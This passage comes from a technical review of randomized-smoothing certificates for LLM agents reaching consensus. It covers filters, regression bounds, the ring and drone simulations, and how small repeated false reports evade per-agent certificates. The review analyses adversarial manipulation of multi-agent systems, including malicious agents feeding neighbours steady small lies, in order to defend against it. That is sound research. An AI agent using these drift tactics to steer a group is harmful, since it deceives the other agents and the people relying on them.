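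The error can be much larger. Suppose the agent keeps only copies below 0.3 or above 0.7, and the input is 0.454. "Low" now wins 90% of the surviving votes, which would suggest a radius of 0.128, but the decision still changes at 0.50, only 0.046 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share between one half and one, there is a filter for which the decision changes arbitrarily close to the input. Someone who knows only σ and the shares among the surviving votes therefore cannot certify any radius.

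### Filters that keep the guarantee

Khilji and colleagues prove that the usual formula remains valid for the votes that survive a filter if the filter keeps exactly the copies inside a fixed, convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The cube of all inputs whose three numbers lie between 0 and 1 is convex. Agent 4 may therefore discard every noisy copy that contains a number below 0 or above 1 and apply the formula to the share of votes among the rest.

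Clipping is safe for a different reason. An agent that clips changes an impossible value of 1.08 to 1.00 and still counts the answer, so no query is dropped. The same applies to any fixed rule the agent uses to repair values after adding the noise, even if the rule is randomized.

Rules that combine several reports can easily break convexity. Suppose an agent with two inputs discards every copy in which both numbers exceed 0.5. The copies it keeps form an L-shape. Khilji and colleagues show that with this shape and σ = 0.15, two inputs 0.01 apart can lead to different decisions, even though the substituted radius is slightly more than 0.01. Convexity can also break when a drone discards positions inside an obstacle, because a straight line from one side to the other may run through the obstacle.

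With a language model, the designer often can't tell what the kept set looks like. If the agent drops malformed answers or refusals, the set is every input that the model answers properly, and there is no reason to expect it to be convex. With trimming, whether the agent drops an answer depends on the other answers in the batch, so there is no fixed set of inputs to which these results could apply.

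### Counting every query

Khilji and colleagues correct the certificate for any fixed filter by keeping the discarded queries in the denominator. This changes only the radius. The winner stays the same because dividing all the counts by the same total does not change their order.

Suppose an agent discards 900 of 1,000 queries, and of the remaining 100, 90 lead to A and 10 to B. The shares among the survivors, 0.9 and 0.1, would give a radius of 1.28σ. The correct shares, out of all 1,000 queries, are 0.09 and 0.01, which give (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)), or 0.49σ. At σ = 0.1, the radius drops from 0.128 to 0.049, and allowing for sampling error at a failure probability of 0.001 reduces it to about 0.02. The short formula would give no certified radius here because 0.09 is less than one half, so the defender needs a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share.

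Khilji and colleagues calculate this bound in two ways and use the smaller result. One way is to count the votes for each rival, and the other is to calculate how much probability can remain after subtracting the shares for A and the discarded queries. The second method comes from *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, in which Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues let a classifier reject noisy pictures it was uncertain about. Neither method requires extra queries.

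In the two examples with separated tails, the corrected formula gives exactly the true distances, 0.010 and 0.046.

Khilji and colleagues also found the mistake in published code. *AuditVotes* (2025) presents a defence for networks that classify points in a graph and reports that a confidence filter raised certified accuracy. It also has a released version for images, which Khilji and colleagues tested. This version keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.9 and then divides by the number of copies kept. The table shows, for each calculation, the share of images counted as correctly classified with a radius above 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for the same ten categories as CIFAR-10.

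| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, dividing by the copies kept | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Filter, dividing by all copies | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

The first row is not a valid certificate. Its apparent gain came entirely from using the wrong denominator, and with the correct count, the filter performs worse than ordinary smoothing. Khilji and colleagues then searched for failures on 128 images, chosen without looking at the model's output. For 12 of them, they found a change smaller than the reported radius that altered the label, and confirmed it with 250,000 new queries each on the original and the changed image. These results apply only to the image version, not the graph certificate.

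A filter can do better if the designer can prove more about its shape. In another experiment, Khilji and colleagues kept only the copies that fell in two separate bands, chosen so that the kept copies spread out no more than the original noise in any direction. This allowed a certificate based on Rényi divergence, the measure behind one of the 2018 bounds. At radius 0.2 it certified 892 of 2,000 images, compared with 725 for the corrected count and 948 for smoothing without a filter.

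For agents, the simplest alternative is to count an unusable response as an answer. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) adds an "uncertain" class that the smoothed classifier can return like any other. An agent could similarly count malformed answers and refusals as votes for "no usable answer". If that class wins, the agent keeps its old state or asks again. Every query counts in the vote, so the original theorem applies without correction.

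The same caution applies to text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes noisy copies of a sentence by replacing words with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group and calculates vote shares from it. Its basic theorem limits how much the vote shares among all the copies can change when an attacker alters a few words, but the shares among the kept copies could change more. If the altered words can affect 10% of the copies and the agent keeps only 20%, up to half of the kept copies could be affected. Wang and colleagues also prove that the calculated radius grows if grouping increases the leader's share, but this does not limit the attacker's effect on the kept copies. The results of Khilji and colleagues cover Gaussian noise, so they do not show whether the method fails with synonyms, but a certificate of this kind needs its own proof that the vote shares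 among the kept copies are stable.

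## What can be guaranteed when the agent's answer is a number?

The certificates described so far guarantee that a decision stays the same. When an agent reports a number, the defender can instead guarantee that the answer changes by no more than a chosen tolerance, ε, as long as the perturbation is smaller than the certified radius r.

This suits the ring better than decision regions, because a tolerance applies equally wherever the agent's state lies.

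### Staying inside an accepted range

Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user choose a range of acceptable answers and a probability P. If f's answer to a noisy copy falls in the range with probability p_A, then it still does so with probability at least P under any perturbation no larger than

r = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

The formula comes from the shifted-probability bound, with P in place of one half. At P = 0.5, the formula becomes the short formula for votes. For the averaging agent with σ = 0.1 and a range from 0.4 to 0.6, p_A is 0.917. The radius is 0.138 for P = 0.5, 0.054 for P = 0.8 and 0.010 for P = 0.9.

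Even when the radius is correct, each answer the agent gives may fall outside the range with probability up to 1 − P, so P is not a confidence level like 1 − α.

These radii apply to a single noisy answer. *RS-Reg* also covers the average of many answers, but its guarantee for a finite number of answers requires limits on how extreme each answer can be.

Trimming removes that requirement. Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, certify the trimmed mean, which makes their method the closest match to what Hu and colleagues compute. The α in the title is the share of answers removed at each end, not the failure probability. If the agent removes its eight lowest and eight highest answers, and at most eight of its answers lie outside the range, then every answer it keeps lies inside the range, and so does their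 average.

If each of 50 answers has a 90% chance of being acceptable, the probability that all 50 are acceptable is 0.5%. Without trimming, the method guarantees an acceptable average only in that case. Removing the highest and lowest 15% of answers raises the guaranteed probability of an acceptable average to 94%, and removing 20% at each end raises it to 99%. To get a radius, the defender calculates the probability with which each answer must be acceptable for the trimmed mean to be acceptable with probability at least P, then uses that probability in place of P in the formula.

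Trimming too few answers can make it impossible to certify any radius. In the worked update, agent 4 collected 17 answers and removed two at each end. For P = 0.9, each answer would have to be acceptable with probability at least 0.933, but the averaging agent only reaches 0.917. If it removed eight at each end and kept the median, a probability of 0.65 would be enough, and the certified radius would be 0.100. Hu and colleagues also let the number of queries vary with the scatter of the answers, whereas this theorem requires the number of answers and the trimming to be fixed in advance.

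Both methods centre the accepted range on f's answer to the exact message. That is awkward for a language model, because its single answer might be the hallucinated 0.90. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, argue that the guarantee should cover the smoothed answer, since the deployed system returns that one. They add that centring the range on the smoothed answer would invalidate the earlier proofs, which is true if the same queries set the range and test it. But the proofs only need the range to be fixed beforehand, so a defender could take its centre from a separate first batch of queries.

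### Limiting how far the average moves

Zhang and Frank centre their certificate on the smoothed answer g(x), which is the plain average of f's answers under noise. They need one further number, C, the variance of those answers. The radius is

r = σ × √(log(1 + ε²/C)),

where log is the natural logarithm.

They derive it with the calculus of variations, but a shorter argument leads to the same bound. Let L be the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one. Averaged over the original cloud, L is 1. The change in g therefore equals the average, over the original cloud, of

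(f's answer − g(x)) × (L − 1).

The average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The first factor has a root-mean-square size of √C. For Gaussian noise, the second has √(exp(|δ|²/σ²) − 1). This gives

change in the answer ≤ √C × √(exp(|δ|²/σ²) − 1),

and setting the right-hand side equal to ε gives the radius.

With σ = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.05 among the answers and ε = 0.05, ε²/C is 1, so r is σ√(log 2), or about 0.083. No perturbation smaller than r can move the average answer by more than 0.05.

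No larger radius can be guaranteed from C alone, because some function reaches the bound. This worst-case function rises exponentially in the direction of the perturbation, whereas the one for votes was a step.

A defender who also knows how steeply g rises at x can usually certify more. Let G be the slope of g in its steepest direction (the length of its gradient). The largest possible change then becomes

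√(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(|δ|²/σ²) − 1 − |δ|²/σ²) + G|δ|.

The second term is the change if g continued in a straight line, and the first limits how far it can bend away from that line. In the example above, G can be anything from 0 to 0.5:

| Slope of g (G) | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 |
| 0.30 | 0.086 |
| 0.42 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 |

Knowing the slope helps most when the average is flat or when f is a straight line. It adds nothing when the slope is near 0.42, because the worst function has that slope when only the variance is known.

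### The 2026 comparisons

Zhang and Frank compared their gradient method with α-smoothing on artificial functions and two image tasks. One artificial function had a low and a high plateau with a narrow transition between them, like an agent that switches abruptly between two answers. At a tolerance of 0.2, the average radius was 0.241 for the gradient method and 0.102 for α-smoothing. On a smooth bowl-shaped function with a tolerance of 0.5, the average radii were nearly equal (0.250 and 0.231).

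The image tasks used a version that also accounts for the average answer and the limits of the output range. One task was to estimate the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, and the other was to estimate a person's age from a photograph. Each test used 100 images, and each method used its best noise level.

| Average certified radius | Digit angle, within 10° | Age, within 6 years |
|---|---|---|
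| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.817 |
| Average, variance and limits | 0.090 | 1.651 |
| The same with the gradient | 0.210 | 2.152 |

On the digits, the version with the gradient did better than α-smoothing, but the version without it did worse. On the ages, α-smoothing gave no radius for 59 of the 100 photographs. It did best there with 49% of the answers removed at each end, which is close to taking the median. The same setting was also best on every artificial function.

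Zhang and Frank set a probability of 0.9 for both methods, but the results aren't quite comparable because this probability means something different in each. For α-smoothing it is the chance that an answer is acceptable, while for their own method it is the confidence that the radius is correct.

Zhang and Frank's confidence level is also approximate, because they estimate C and G from samples and treat the estimates as normally distributed. They consider this accurate from about 10,000 samples. When they searched for harmful perturbations on the digits, they found some inside the certified radius for two of the 100 images. In the worse case, a perturbation 39% as large as the radius was enough. They attribute these failures to sampling error, and two in 100 is below the rate their confidence level allows. The true number could be higher, because a search can miss harmful perturbations.

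An agent whose state lies between 0 and 1 can avoid the approximation. In 2009, Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published a bound that holds for any number of answers, provided the answers lie in a limited range. At a failure probability of 0.001, it adds 0.037 to the measured standard deviation with 10,000 queries and 0.37 with 100. The radius in the example drops from 0.083 to 0.053 with 10,000 queries and to 0.012 with 100. For language-model agents, the number of queries makes a strictly valid certificate of this kind expensive.

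All these radii apply to the exact average, but the agent reports an average of finitely many answers. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging 100 of them gives a typical error of 0.005.

### When an error is guaranteed to shrink

The variance gives a simple condition under which small errors get smaller as they pass through an agent. For Gaussian noise, the slope of g in any direction equals the covariance between f's answer and the noise in that direction, divided by σ². A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If s is the standard deviation of the answers (so that s² = C), this gives

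G ≤ s × σ / σ² = s/σ.

If the answers vary less than the injected noise, the slope is below 1, so a small enough error in the input causes a smaller error in the average.

The bound on the change in the answer shows how small the error has to be. With s = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, it gives:

| Size of the perturbation | Largest possible change in the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.027 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 |
| 0.15 | 0.146 |
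| 0.20 | 0.366 |

Errors of up to about 0.153 are guaranteed to shrink, but larger ones are not, although a particular agent may still shrink them.

The bound does roughly what Hu and colleagues wanted from the ratio r/σ, but it uses s/σ, accounts for the size of the error and has been proved. The receiving agent can also apply it, since Agent 4 can measure s at the numbers it received. If the true input is at most 0.10 away from those numbers, Agent 4's answer is at most 0.066 from the one it should have given.

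Hallucinations can void the guarantee. For example, an averaging agent has s = 0.058 at σ = 0.1. If it also invents a value of 0.90 in 5% of its calls, s rises to 0.104, just above the noise level. False reports still shift its average answer no more than before, but the variance no longer proves this.

### An agent that averages gains nothing

For an agent that averages its three numbers, the effect of smoothing can be written out in one line. A noisy copy leads to the answer

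(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3,

where the e's are the added noise. Their average is zero, so the second part disappears and the smoothed answer is the ordinary average. Trimming equally at both ends changes nothing, because the answers lie symmetrically around that average. This explains why an error of 0.30 in one report moved the averaging agent by 0.10 at both noise levels in the earlier table. Without smoothing, it moves the agent by the same amount.

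The gradient certificate is exact for this agent. The agent's slope is 1/√3, or 0.577, which is the most its variance allows, so the bending term is zero. A tolerance of 0.05 gives a radius of 0.087, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves the average by 0.05. But the unprotected agent has the same radius, so the certificate measures robustness that the agent already had without smoothing.

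The result holds for every agent that forms a weighted sum. With or without smoothing, an agent that leaves out its own state and averages its two neighbours passes on half of the error, 0.15, and an agent that copies agent 3 passes on all 0.30.

### Do language models average?

How much this matters depends on what the models do with the numbers they receive. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 agents mostly averaged the numbers, though some left their own state out of the average, and two agents that kept copying each other swapped values indefinitely.

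Several later studies also find something close to a weighted sum. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five agents discuss a fictional person for 20 rounds, scored the tone of each message and fitted a weighted average to the scores. The fit was almost perfect for DeepSeek V3 (total squared error 0.009), less close for Qwen 2.5 (0.107) and worst for Mistral Large (1.103). The prompt told the agents to combine the others' messages with their own earlier opinions, which must have encouraged averaging.

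*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reports that a weighted average with a constant pull towards each agent's initial belief closely fits how agents update across several model families. This pull reduces the weight of a false report. If the pull accounts for a fifth of the update, the error of 0.1 becomes 0.08. But the rule is still a weighted sum, so smoothing doesn't reduce the error any further.

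Other results show that averaging does not always describe how agents' opinions change. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents reached agreement, but not at the value that simple averaging predicts. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that no averaging rule can reproduce a discussion in which opinions move outside their initial range.

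Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the update rule directly. Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters started with a set level of confidence in a claim, saw another agent's level, and gave a new one. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new levels lay outside the range between the two original levels. Much of this was drift that also occurred when no other agent spoke, and after allowing for it, the share was 4% to 38%. When the two original levels were at least 0.30 apart, 5% to 24% of the updates moved away from the other agent's level.

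Even so, Dhayalkar judges that averaging predicts single steps reasonably well. The error from averaging was 1.3 to 4.1 times that of a rule fitted to each model, and small departures from averaging can add up over many rounds. The claims were also factual or contested, and the models had their own leanings on them. They have weaker leanings about a bare number, as in the ring.

Newer models do not average exactly either. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how beliefs changed when one agent put them into words and others read them. The two GPT-5.4 models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, Llama 4 Scout shifted them all downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 amplified mainly the negative ones. Smoothing does not remove a uniform shift, because adding a constant to every answer adds the same constant to their average.

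These studies suggest that a weighted sum is a fair first approximation of one update, though models depart from it in different ways. A designer can easily test a particular agent by changing one report in steps and plotting the average answer. Where the plot is a straight line, smoothing will not reduce a steady error.

### Where smoothing changes the result

Smoothing helps when an agent overreacts to particular inputs. For example, agent 4 might average as usual but answer 0.90 whenever agent 3 reports a value between 0.73 and 0.75. An attacker who discovers this can send 0.74 and move the state from 0.50 to 0.90. At σ = 0.1, only about 8% of the noisy copies fall in that narrow band, so the smoothed answer is about 0.62. Discarding the highest and lowest tenth of the answers removes most of the remaining overreaction. This leaves an error close to 0.10, the ordinary effect of one false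 report on an average.

Abrupt switches are similar, but the size of the error matters more. Suppose an agent answers 0.1 on one side of a border and 0.9 on the other. An error of 0.02 that crosses the border moves the unprotected answer by 0.80, but moves the smoothed average by at most 0.064 when σ = 0.1. An error of 0.30 centred on the border still moves the smoothed average by 0.69, because most of the noisy copies fall on the other side.

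Smoothing can also weaken a useful check. Suppose agent 4, whose state is 0.50, ignores any report more than 0.2 away from its own state. It then rejects the false report of 0.74. If it first adds noise with σ = 0.1 to both numbers, they fall within 0.2 of each other in about 39% of the noisy copies, and the false report influences those answers. A designer should therefore apply such a check to the original message, before adding any noise.

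Randomized smoothing shows the same mix of benefits and drawbacks in trajectory prediction, a related numerical task. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested programs that predict where a vehicle will drive next. The attacker was the vehicle's driver, who slightly altered its past path to mislead the prediction. The defence averaged the predictions for 20 noisy versions of the path. Some tests added noise to the positions, and others added it to the steering and acceleration that produced them.

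The table shows the average prediction error in metres for two programs, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on a simulated left turn and on real roundabouts. The attack could shift the path by up to 0.25 metres. The smoothed versions were not retrained, and they add noise of 0.25 metres to the positions for Trajectron++ and a comparable amount to the controls for ADAPT.

| Program and setting | No attack | Attack | No attack, smoothed | Attack, smoothed |
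|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turn | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| ADAPT, left turn | 1.17 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| Trajectron++, roundabout | 0.12 | 4.99 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| ADAPT, roundabout | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The gain was by far the largest where a shift of at most 0.25 metres had thrown the prediction off by almost five metres. Averaging over nearby inputs should reduce this kind of overreaction. Smoothing had little room to help where the attack had little effect.

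Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy without an attack only marginally, if at all, but Trajectron++'s error without an attack nearly tripled on the roundabout. Adding the noise during training as well, and applying it to the controls, worked much better under attack, reducing the error to 0.49 metres. The error without an attack was 0.38 metres. The smallest noise level usually gave the best results. At the high end, position noise of one metre raised ADAPT's error on the left turn to 6.58 metres without any attack.

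The protection in this study is empirical. Schumann and colleagues computed no certified radius and left open whether the guarantees of α-smoothing would be tight enough to be useful for predicted paths. They also described no attack designed specifically against the smoothed predictions. Most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues examined failed that kind of test.

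## What have simulations with language-model agents shown?

Hu and colleagues tested their defence in two simulations, one with the ring of ten agents and one with ten drones. In both, the defended agents ended up much closer to where they would have been without an attack. It is unclear which part of the defence achieved this, and the Gaussian noise may have contributed little.

### The ring

GPT-3.5-Turbo chose each agent's new state, and all ten agents updated at the same time. Hu and colleagues compared three conditions: no attack, an attack without the defence, and an attack by the same agents with the defence in place. The agents started from the same fixed values each time. A single "misinformation probability" set how often false reports occurred, and the model's own hallucinations added to these. The plotted runs last about 50 rounds.

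Hu and colleagues measured the distance between each normal agent's final state under attack and its final state in the run without an attack. Normal agents are those that the attack did not affect directly. The average distance was 0.1251 without the defence and 0.0129 with it. They report a reduction of 90.24%, but these averages give 89.7%. The text probably misstates the undefended average, because their chart labels it as 0.1323, which gives a reduction of 90.2%.

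The undefended agents kept oscillating, so their final states depend partly on when the simulation stopped. The measure also doesn't show whether the agents agreed with one another. An average distance of 0.0129 could mean that they all settled on the same slightly wrong value, or that their values still differed slightly.

A fourth condition, with the defence but no attack, would have shown how much the defence reduces performance when every message is true. The reduction can be large. Ahmed's grid robots reached their goals much less often once smoothing chose their moves.

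### The drones

In the second simulation, ten drones started from random positions in a space of 2,000 by 2,000 by 1,000 metres and had to gather in a set formation. The attackers sent false positions, which made their neighbours swerve to avoid collisions that would not have happened, and the formation broke up. With the defence, the drones flew much as they had without an attack.

Hu and colleagues show this result in plots of the flight paths and the final positions from above, but give no numbers for the distance from the intended formation or near-collisions. On a plot eight centimetres wide, ten metres of this airspace take up 0.4 millimetres, so readers cannot tell from the plots whether the drones kept a safe distance.

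### What Hu and colleagues leave out

The preprint does not give the noise level σ, the query counts, the variance thresholds, the share of answers trimmed, how many agents were malicious, how often they lied or how large their lies were. It also reports no measured radius and tests no part of the defence on its own. Hu and colleagues posted it on 5 July 2025, nine days after the journal accepted the paper, so the published article probably has the same gaps.

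The preprint also mentions no repeated runs, so each result may come from a single run. Runs with the same starting values can still differ, because the language model's answers vary and the false reports may fall in different rounds. Two runs without an attack could therefore end at different values. Without knowing how large that difference typically is, a reader can't tell whether 0.0129 is a remaining effect of the attack or ordinary variation.

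Other experiments suggest that this variation can be large. Anand and Pappas ran two batches of ten trials with two attackers, no filter and apparently the same settings. The honest agents agreed in 10% of trials in one batch and 30% in the other. Berdoz and colleagues ran each of their settings 25 times, which still leaves considerable uncertainty. If 15 of 25 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 41% to 77%.

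### How much repeated queries can explain

Suppose agent 4 asks a neighbour for its state 11 times, and each reply independently has a 30% chance of being a lie, always in the same direction. The median reply is false only if at least six of the replies are, which happens about 8% of the time. This improvement involves no Gaussian noise. But a neighbour that always lies gives the same false answer every time.

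The effect on the whole ring is easy to calculate if every agent averages the three numbers it has. The table shows how far one agent moves the average state of the ten agents in 50 rounds, averaged over many runs, if it sometimes reports a value 0.10 above its true state.

| When the agent lies | One reply | Median of 11 replies | Median of 21 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in 30% of replies | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
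| In 30% of rounds, with the same lie in every reply | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Always | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the first row, 21 replies remove 91% of the error, about as much as the whole defence removed in the ring experiment. Repeated queries alone could therefore produce a gain of that size, but the settings are invented, so this doesn't show what happened in that experiment.

Hu and colleagues use a trimmed mean, which can be much less effective than a median. If an agent removes the two highest and two lowest of 11 replies, the average error falls by 84% when 10% of replies are false, but by only about a third when 30% are false. Repeated queries can therefore explain most of the gain only if false replies were fairly rare or the trimming was heavy.

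The explanation also depends on how the simulation generated the lies. The threat model uses one draw per round, as in the second row of the table. But if the program applied the misinformation probability to each reply separately, the first row is more applicable.

A third possibility is that the lies never reached the defended agents. If the program calculated accurate verified reports even for malicious agents, it would have replaced their false reports with true ones, which a real attacker would not allow.

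Hallucinations may not be independent from one query to the next either. Tan and colleagues found errors that models repeated in all 15 of their sampled answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether models are more likely to repeat errors when they reason, which means working through a problem in writing before answering. He compared each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model otherwise identical, and had them answer each of 1,171 benchmark problems eight times.

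In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. On balance, voting captured about the same share of the possible improvement on those mathematics problems with reasoning on or off.

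For the ring, an average error rate is therefore not enough to predict the benefit of asking again. Suppose a model gives a false value in 30% of its replies overall, but always for a fifth of its inputs and 12.5% of the time for the others. The median of 11 replies is then false about 20% of the time, compared with 8% if the errors were independent.

### Whether the results support the certificate

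Hu and colleagues' theorem has a proof, so it doesn't need experimental support. Experiments can test whether the agents meet the theorem's conditions and whether the certified radius is large enough to cover the lies they receive. The preprint says its results "empirically validate our theoretical guarantees", but it doesn't report the size of the perturbation or the radius at each update, which are needed for both tests.

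The experiment also measures how far a state has moved after many updates, not whether a single decision stays in its region. A defence without a certificate could achieve the same reduction.

There is also reason to doubt that the noise caused the gain. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 agents mostly averaged, and adding noise does not change how much of a steady lie an averaging agent passes on. If the agents in the ring behaved similarly, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as filtering out occasional lies or averaging away the model's erratic answers. Noise could still have helped where the model overreacted to particular numbers.

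### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the ring experiment, with GPT-3.5 or a newer model. The journal's page for Hu and colleagues' paper lists no citations in Crossref, Web of Science or Scopus. Later experiments with language-model agents, including those of Lee and colleagues, have tested other defences.

The results of Anand and Pappas are the most informative here because their filter trims extreme values without adding noise or repeating queries, so they show how much trimming alone can help. Anand and Pappas used a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and varied its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. At 0.7, the highest temperature they tried, a fully connected group with two attackers never reached agreement in ten trials without the filter and always did with it.

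The filter also raised the rate of agreement when there were no attackers, from 60% to 100%, again in ten trials with the filter and ten without. Some of the gain in the ring could therefore come from steadying the agents themselves rather than from countering the attackers.

The comparison is limited because the filter works across many senders, not on repeated answers from one. In a second network, where not every agent could receive messages from every other, the filter added little because the agents usually agreed without it.

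### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Two studies of other systems show how to isolate the effect of the noise. *SmoothGuard* (2025), a defence for language models that also process images, tests one model at several noise levels. Accuracy was highest at levels of about 0.1 to 0.2 and declined gradually above 0.3. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* compares two kinds of noise on the same trained detector, so only the noise differs. As a further control, it adds noise to randomly chosen input features, equal in number to those the proposed method uses.

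A similar experiment on the ring would need the following steps.

1. Vary σ and include zero. At σ = 0 the agent receives identical copies, but its answers can still differ because the language model is random. Any gain at this setting comes from repetition and trimming.
2. Keep the number of queries fixed. This means switching off the variance rule, which would add queries as σ rises.
3. Compare steady and intermittent lies with the same average size. For example, one attacker could add 0.30 in 30% of its replies and another could add 0.09 every time. Among undefended averaging agents, both have the same effect on average.
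4. Include runs without lies, with and without the defence.
5. Record the size of the perturbation and the certified radius at every update. The experimenter knows the true states, so the program can run each smoothed agent on both the true input and the received one. Whenever the perturbation is smaller than the radius, the two majority votes should fall in the same region, except for rare sampling errors.
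6. Repeat every condition with many sets of starting values, using the same sets throughout.

The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the gain | Intermittent lies | Steady lies | No lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries to the neighbour | Gain already at σ = 0 | No gain | No gain |
| Averaging away the agent's own erratic answers | Gain already at σ = 0 | Gain already at σ = 0 | Gain already at σ = 0 |
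| Gaussian noise | Extra gain when σ is above 0 | Gain only when σ is above 0 | Possible loss of accuracy |

The fifth step would also show how often the certificate applies. With 100 queries at σ = 0.1, the certified radius can be at most 0.150, so no certificate could cover a lie of 0.30, and the certificate could not explain any reduction in the damage from such lies.

The number of repetitions needed depends on how much the runs vary. If the final deviation has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, 25 runs determine its average to within about 0.01. That is enough to confirm a fall from 0.125 to 0.013, but not to tell whether a version of the defence that ends at 0.013 is better than one that ends at 0.026.

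A single 50-round run of the full experiment takes 21,000 model calls, with 20 queries for each agent's own decision and 11 to each neighbour. A test on one agent would answer much of the question about noise with fewer calls. The experimenter could take 20 typical inputs, each in a true and a falsified version, and query the agent 100 times on each version at four noise levels, including zero. These 16,000 calls would show directly whether adding noise brings the answers to the falsified inputs closer to the answers to the true ones.

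## Do guarantees for single agents protect the whole network?

A certificate covers one decision by one agent, but a designer cares about the outcome for the whole group. Hu and colleagues claim that errors shrink as they pass from agent to agent, and that the share of malicious agents a network can tolerate grows with its smallest certified radius. They give no proof of either claim, and neither holds for the averaging ring.

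### Errors along a chain

The first claim concerns a chain in which each agent's answer becomes the next agent's input. To predict the error left after k agents, Hu and colleagues multiply their single-agent factors:

|δ₁| × (1 − Φ(r₁/σ)) × (1 − Φ(r₂/σ)) × … × (1 − Φ(r_k/σ)).

If every radius equals σ, each factor is 0.16, so three agents should reduce an error of 0.30 to about 0.001. No factor can exceed one half, so even an agent that only copies its neighbour should at least halve the error.

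A proof would need a limit on the error each agent can pass on, and that limit must hold for every error size that occurs along the way. In a chain where each agent listens only to the one before it, the designer could apply these limits in turn. The variance bound for numerical answers is one such limit. If every agent's answers have a standard deviation of 0.05 at σ = 0.1, this bound limits an error of 0.10 to at most 0.066 after one agent, 0.037 after two and 0.019 after three.

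The ring is different because each state enters three inputs: the agent's own and those of its two neighbours. Suppose all ten states are 0.05 too high. Each agent's input then has a perturbation of size 0.05 × √3 = 0.087, and its new state is off by 0.05, which is 58% of that size. After ten rounds, all ten states are still 0.05 too high, because every new state is again copied into three inputs. Multiplying the 58% factor over ten rounds would give only 0.4% of the error, which is far too low.

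No consensus rule can avoid this if its agents keep their values once they all agree. Agents that have wrongly settled on 0.55 receive the same inputs as agents that were right to settle there.

An outside reference can stop the error from persisting. One example is the constant pull towards initial beliefs that Abedini and colleagues found. If this pull makes up a fifth of each update, a shared error shrinks by a fifth every round, but agents with different starting values never fully agree.

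### A small lie repeated for 30 rounds

Now let agent 3 update its own state honestly but tell both neighbours a value 0.1 too high. Every agent averages its three numbers. Without the lie, each state counts for one third in three different averages, so the sum of the ten states stays the same. With the lie, agents 2 and 4 each end up 0.1/3 higher than they otherwise would. The average of all ten states therefore rises in every round by

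2 × 0.1 / (3 × 10) ≈ 0.0067.

The rise does not depend on the current states, so it adds up to 0.2 after 30 rounds. If all agents start at 0.50, their average reaches 0.70. Agents 2 and 4 are then at about 0.78, and agent 8, on the opposite side, is at about 0.63. Clipping reports at 1 would slow the drift only later.

The certificates do not prevent this. Suppose the designer certifies whether agent 4's average exceeds 0.6. For each round, the table shows the average of the true states of agents 3, 4 and 5, the exact radius around those three states, and agent 4's new state after the false report.

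| Round | Average of the true inputs | Exact radius | Agent 4's new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.173 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.128 | 0.559 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.107 | 0.572 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.086 | 0.584 |
| 7 | 0.572 | 0.049 | 0.605 |

The perturbation has a size of 0.1 in every round, so it lies within the radius for the first four rounds. Each of those certificates is correct, since agent 4 would have stayed below 0.6 whether or not that round's message was perturbed. But each certificate guarantees only that the number stays within a region. The number can still move inside it, and the next certificate starts from numbers that already contain the earlier errors. From the fifth round the radius is too small, and in the seventh agent 4 crosses 0.6.

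With the pull towards initial beliefs, the same lie would raise the group's average by at most 0.027, however long it continued.

### How many malicious agents?

Hu and colleagues' second claim is that the tolerable share of malicious agents is proportional to r_min/δ_max, the smallest certified radius divided by the largest false change. They give no constant of proportionality and do not define what the network must achieve to count as tolerating the attack. A proof would need both, and would also have to account for the connections between agents and the number of rounds.

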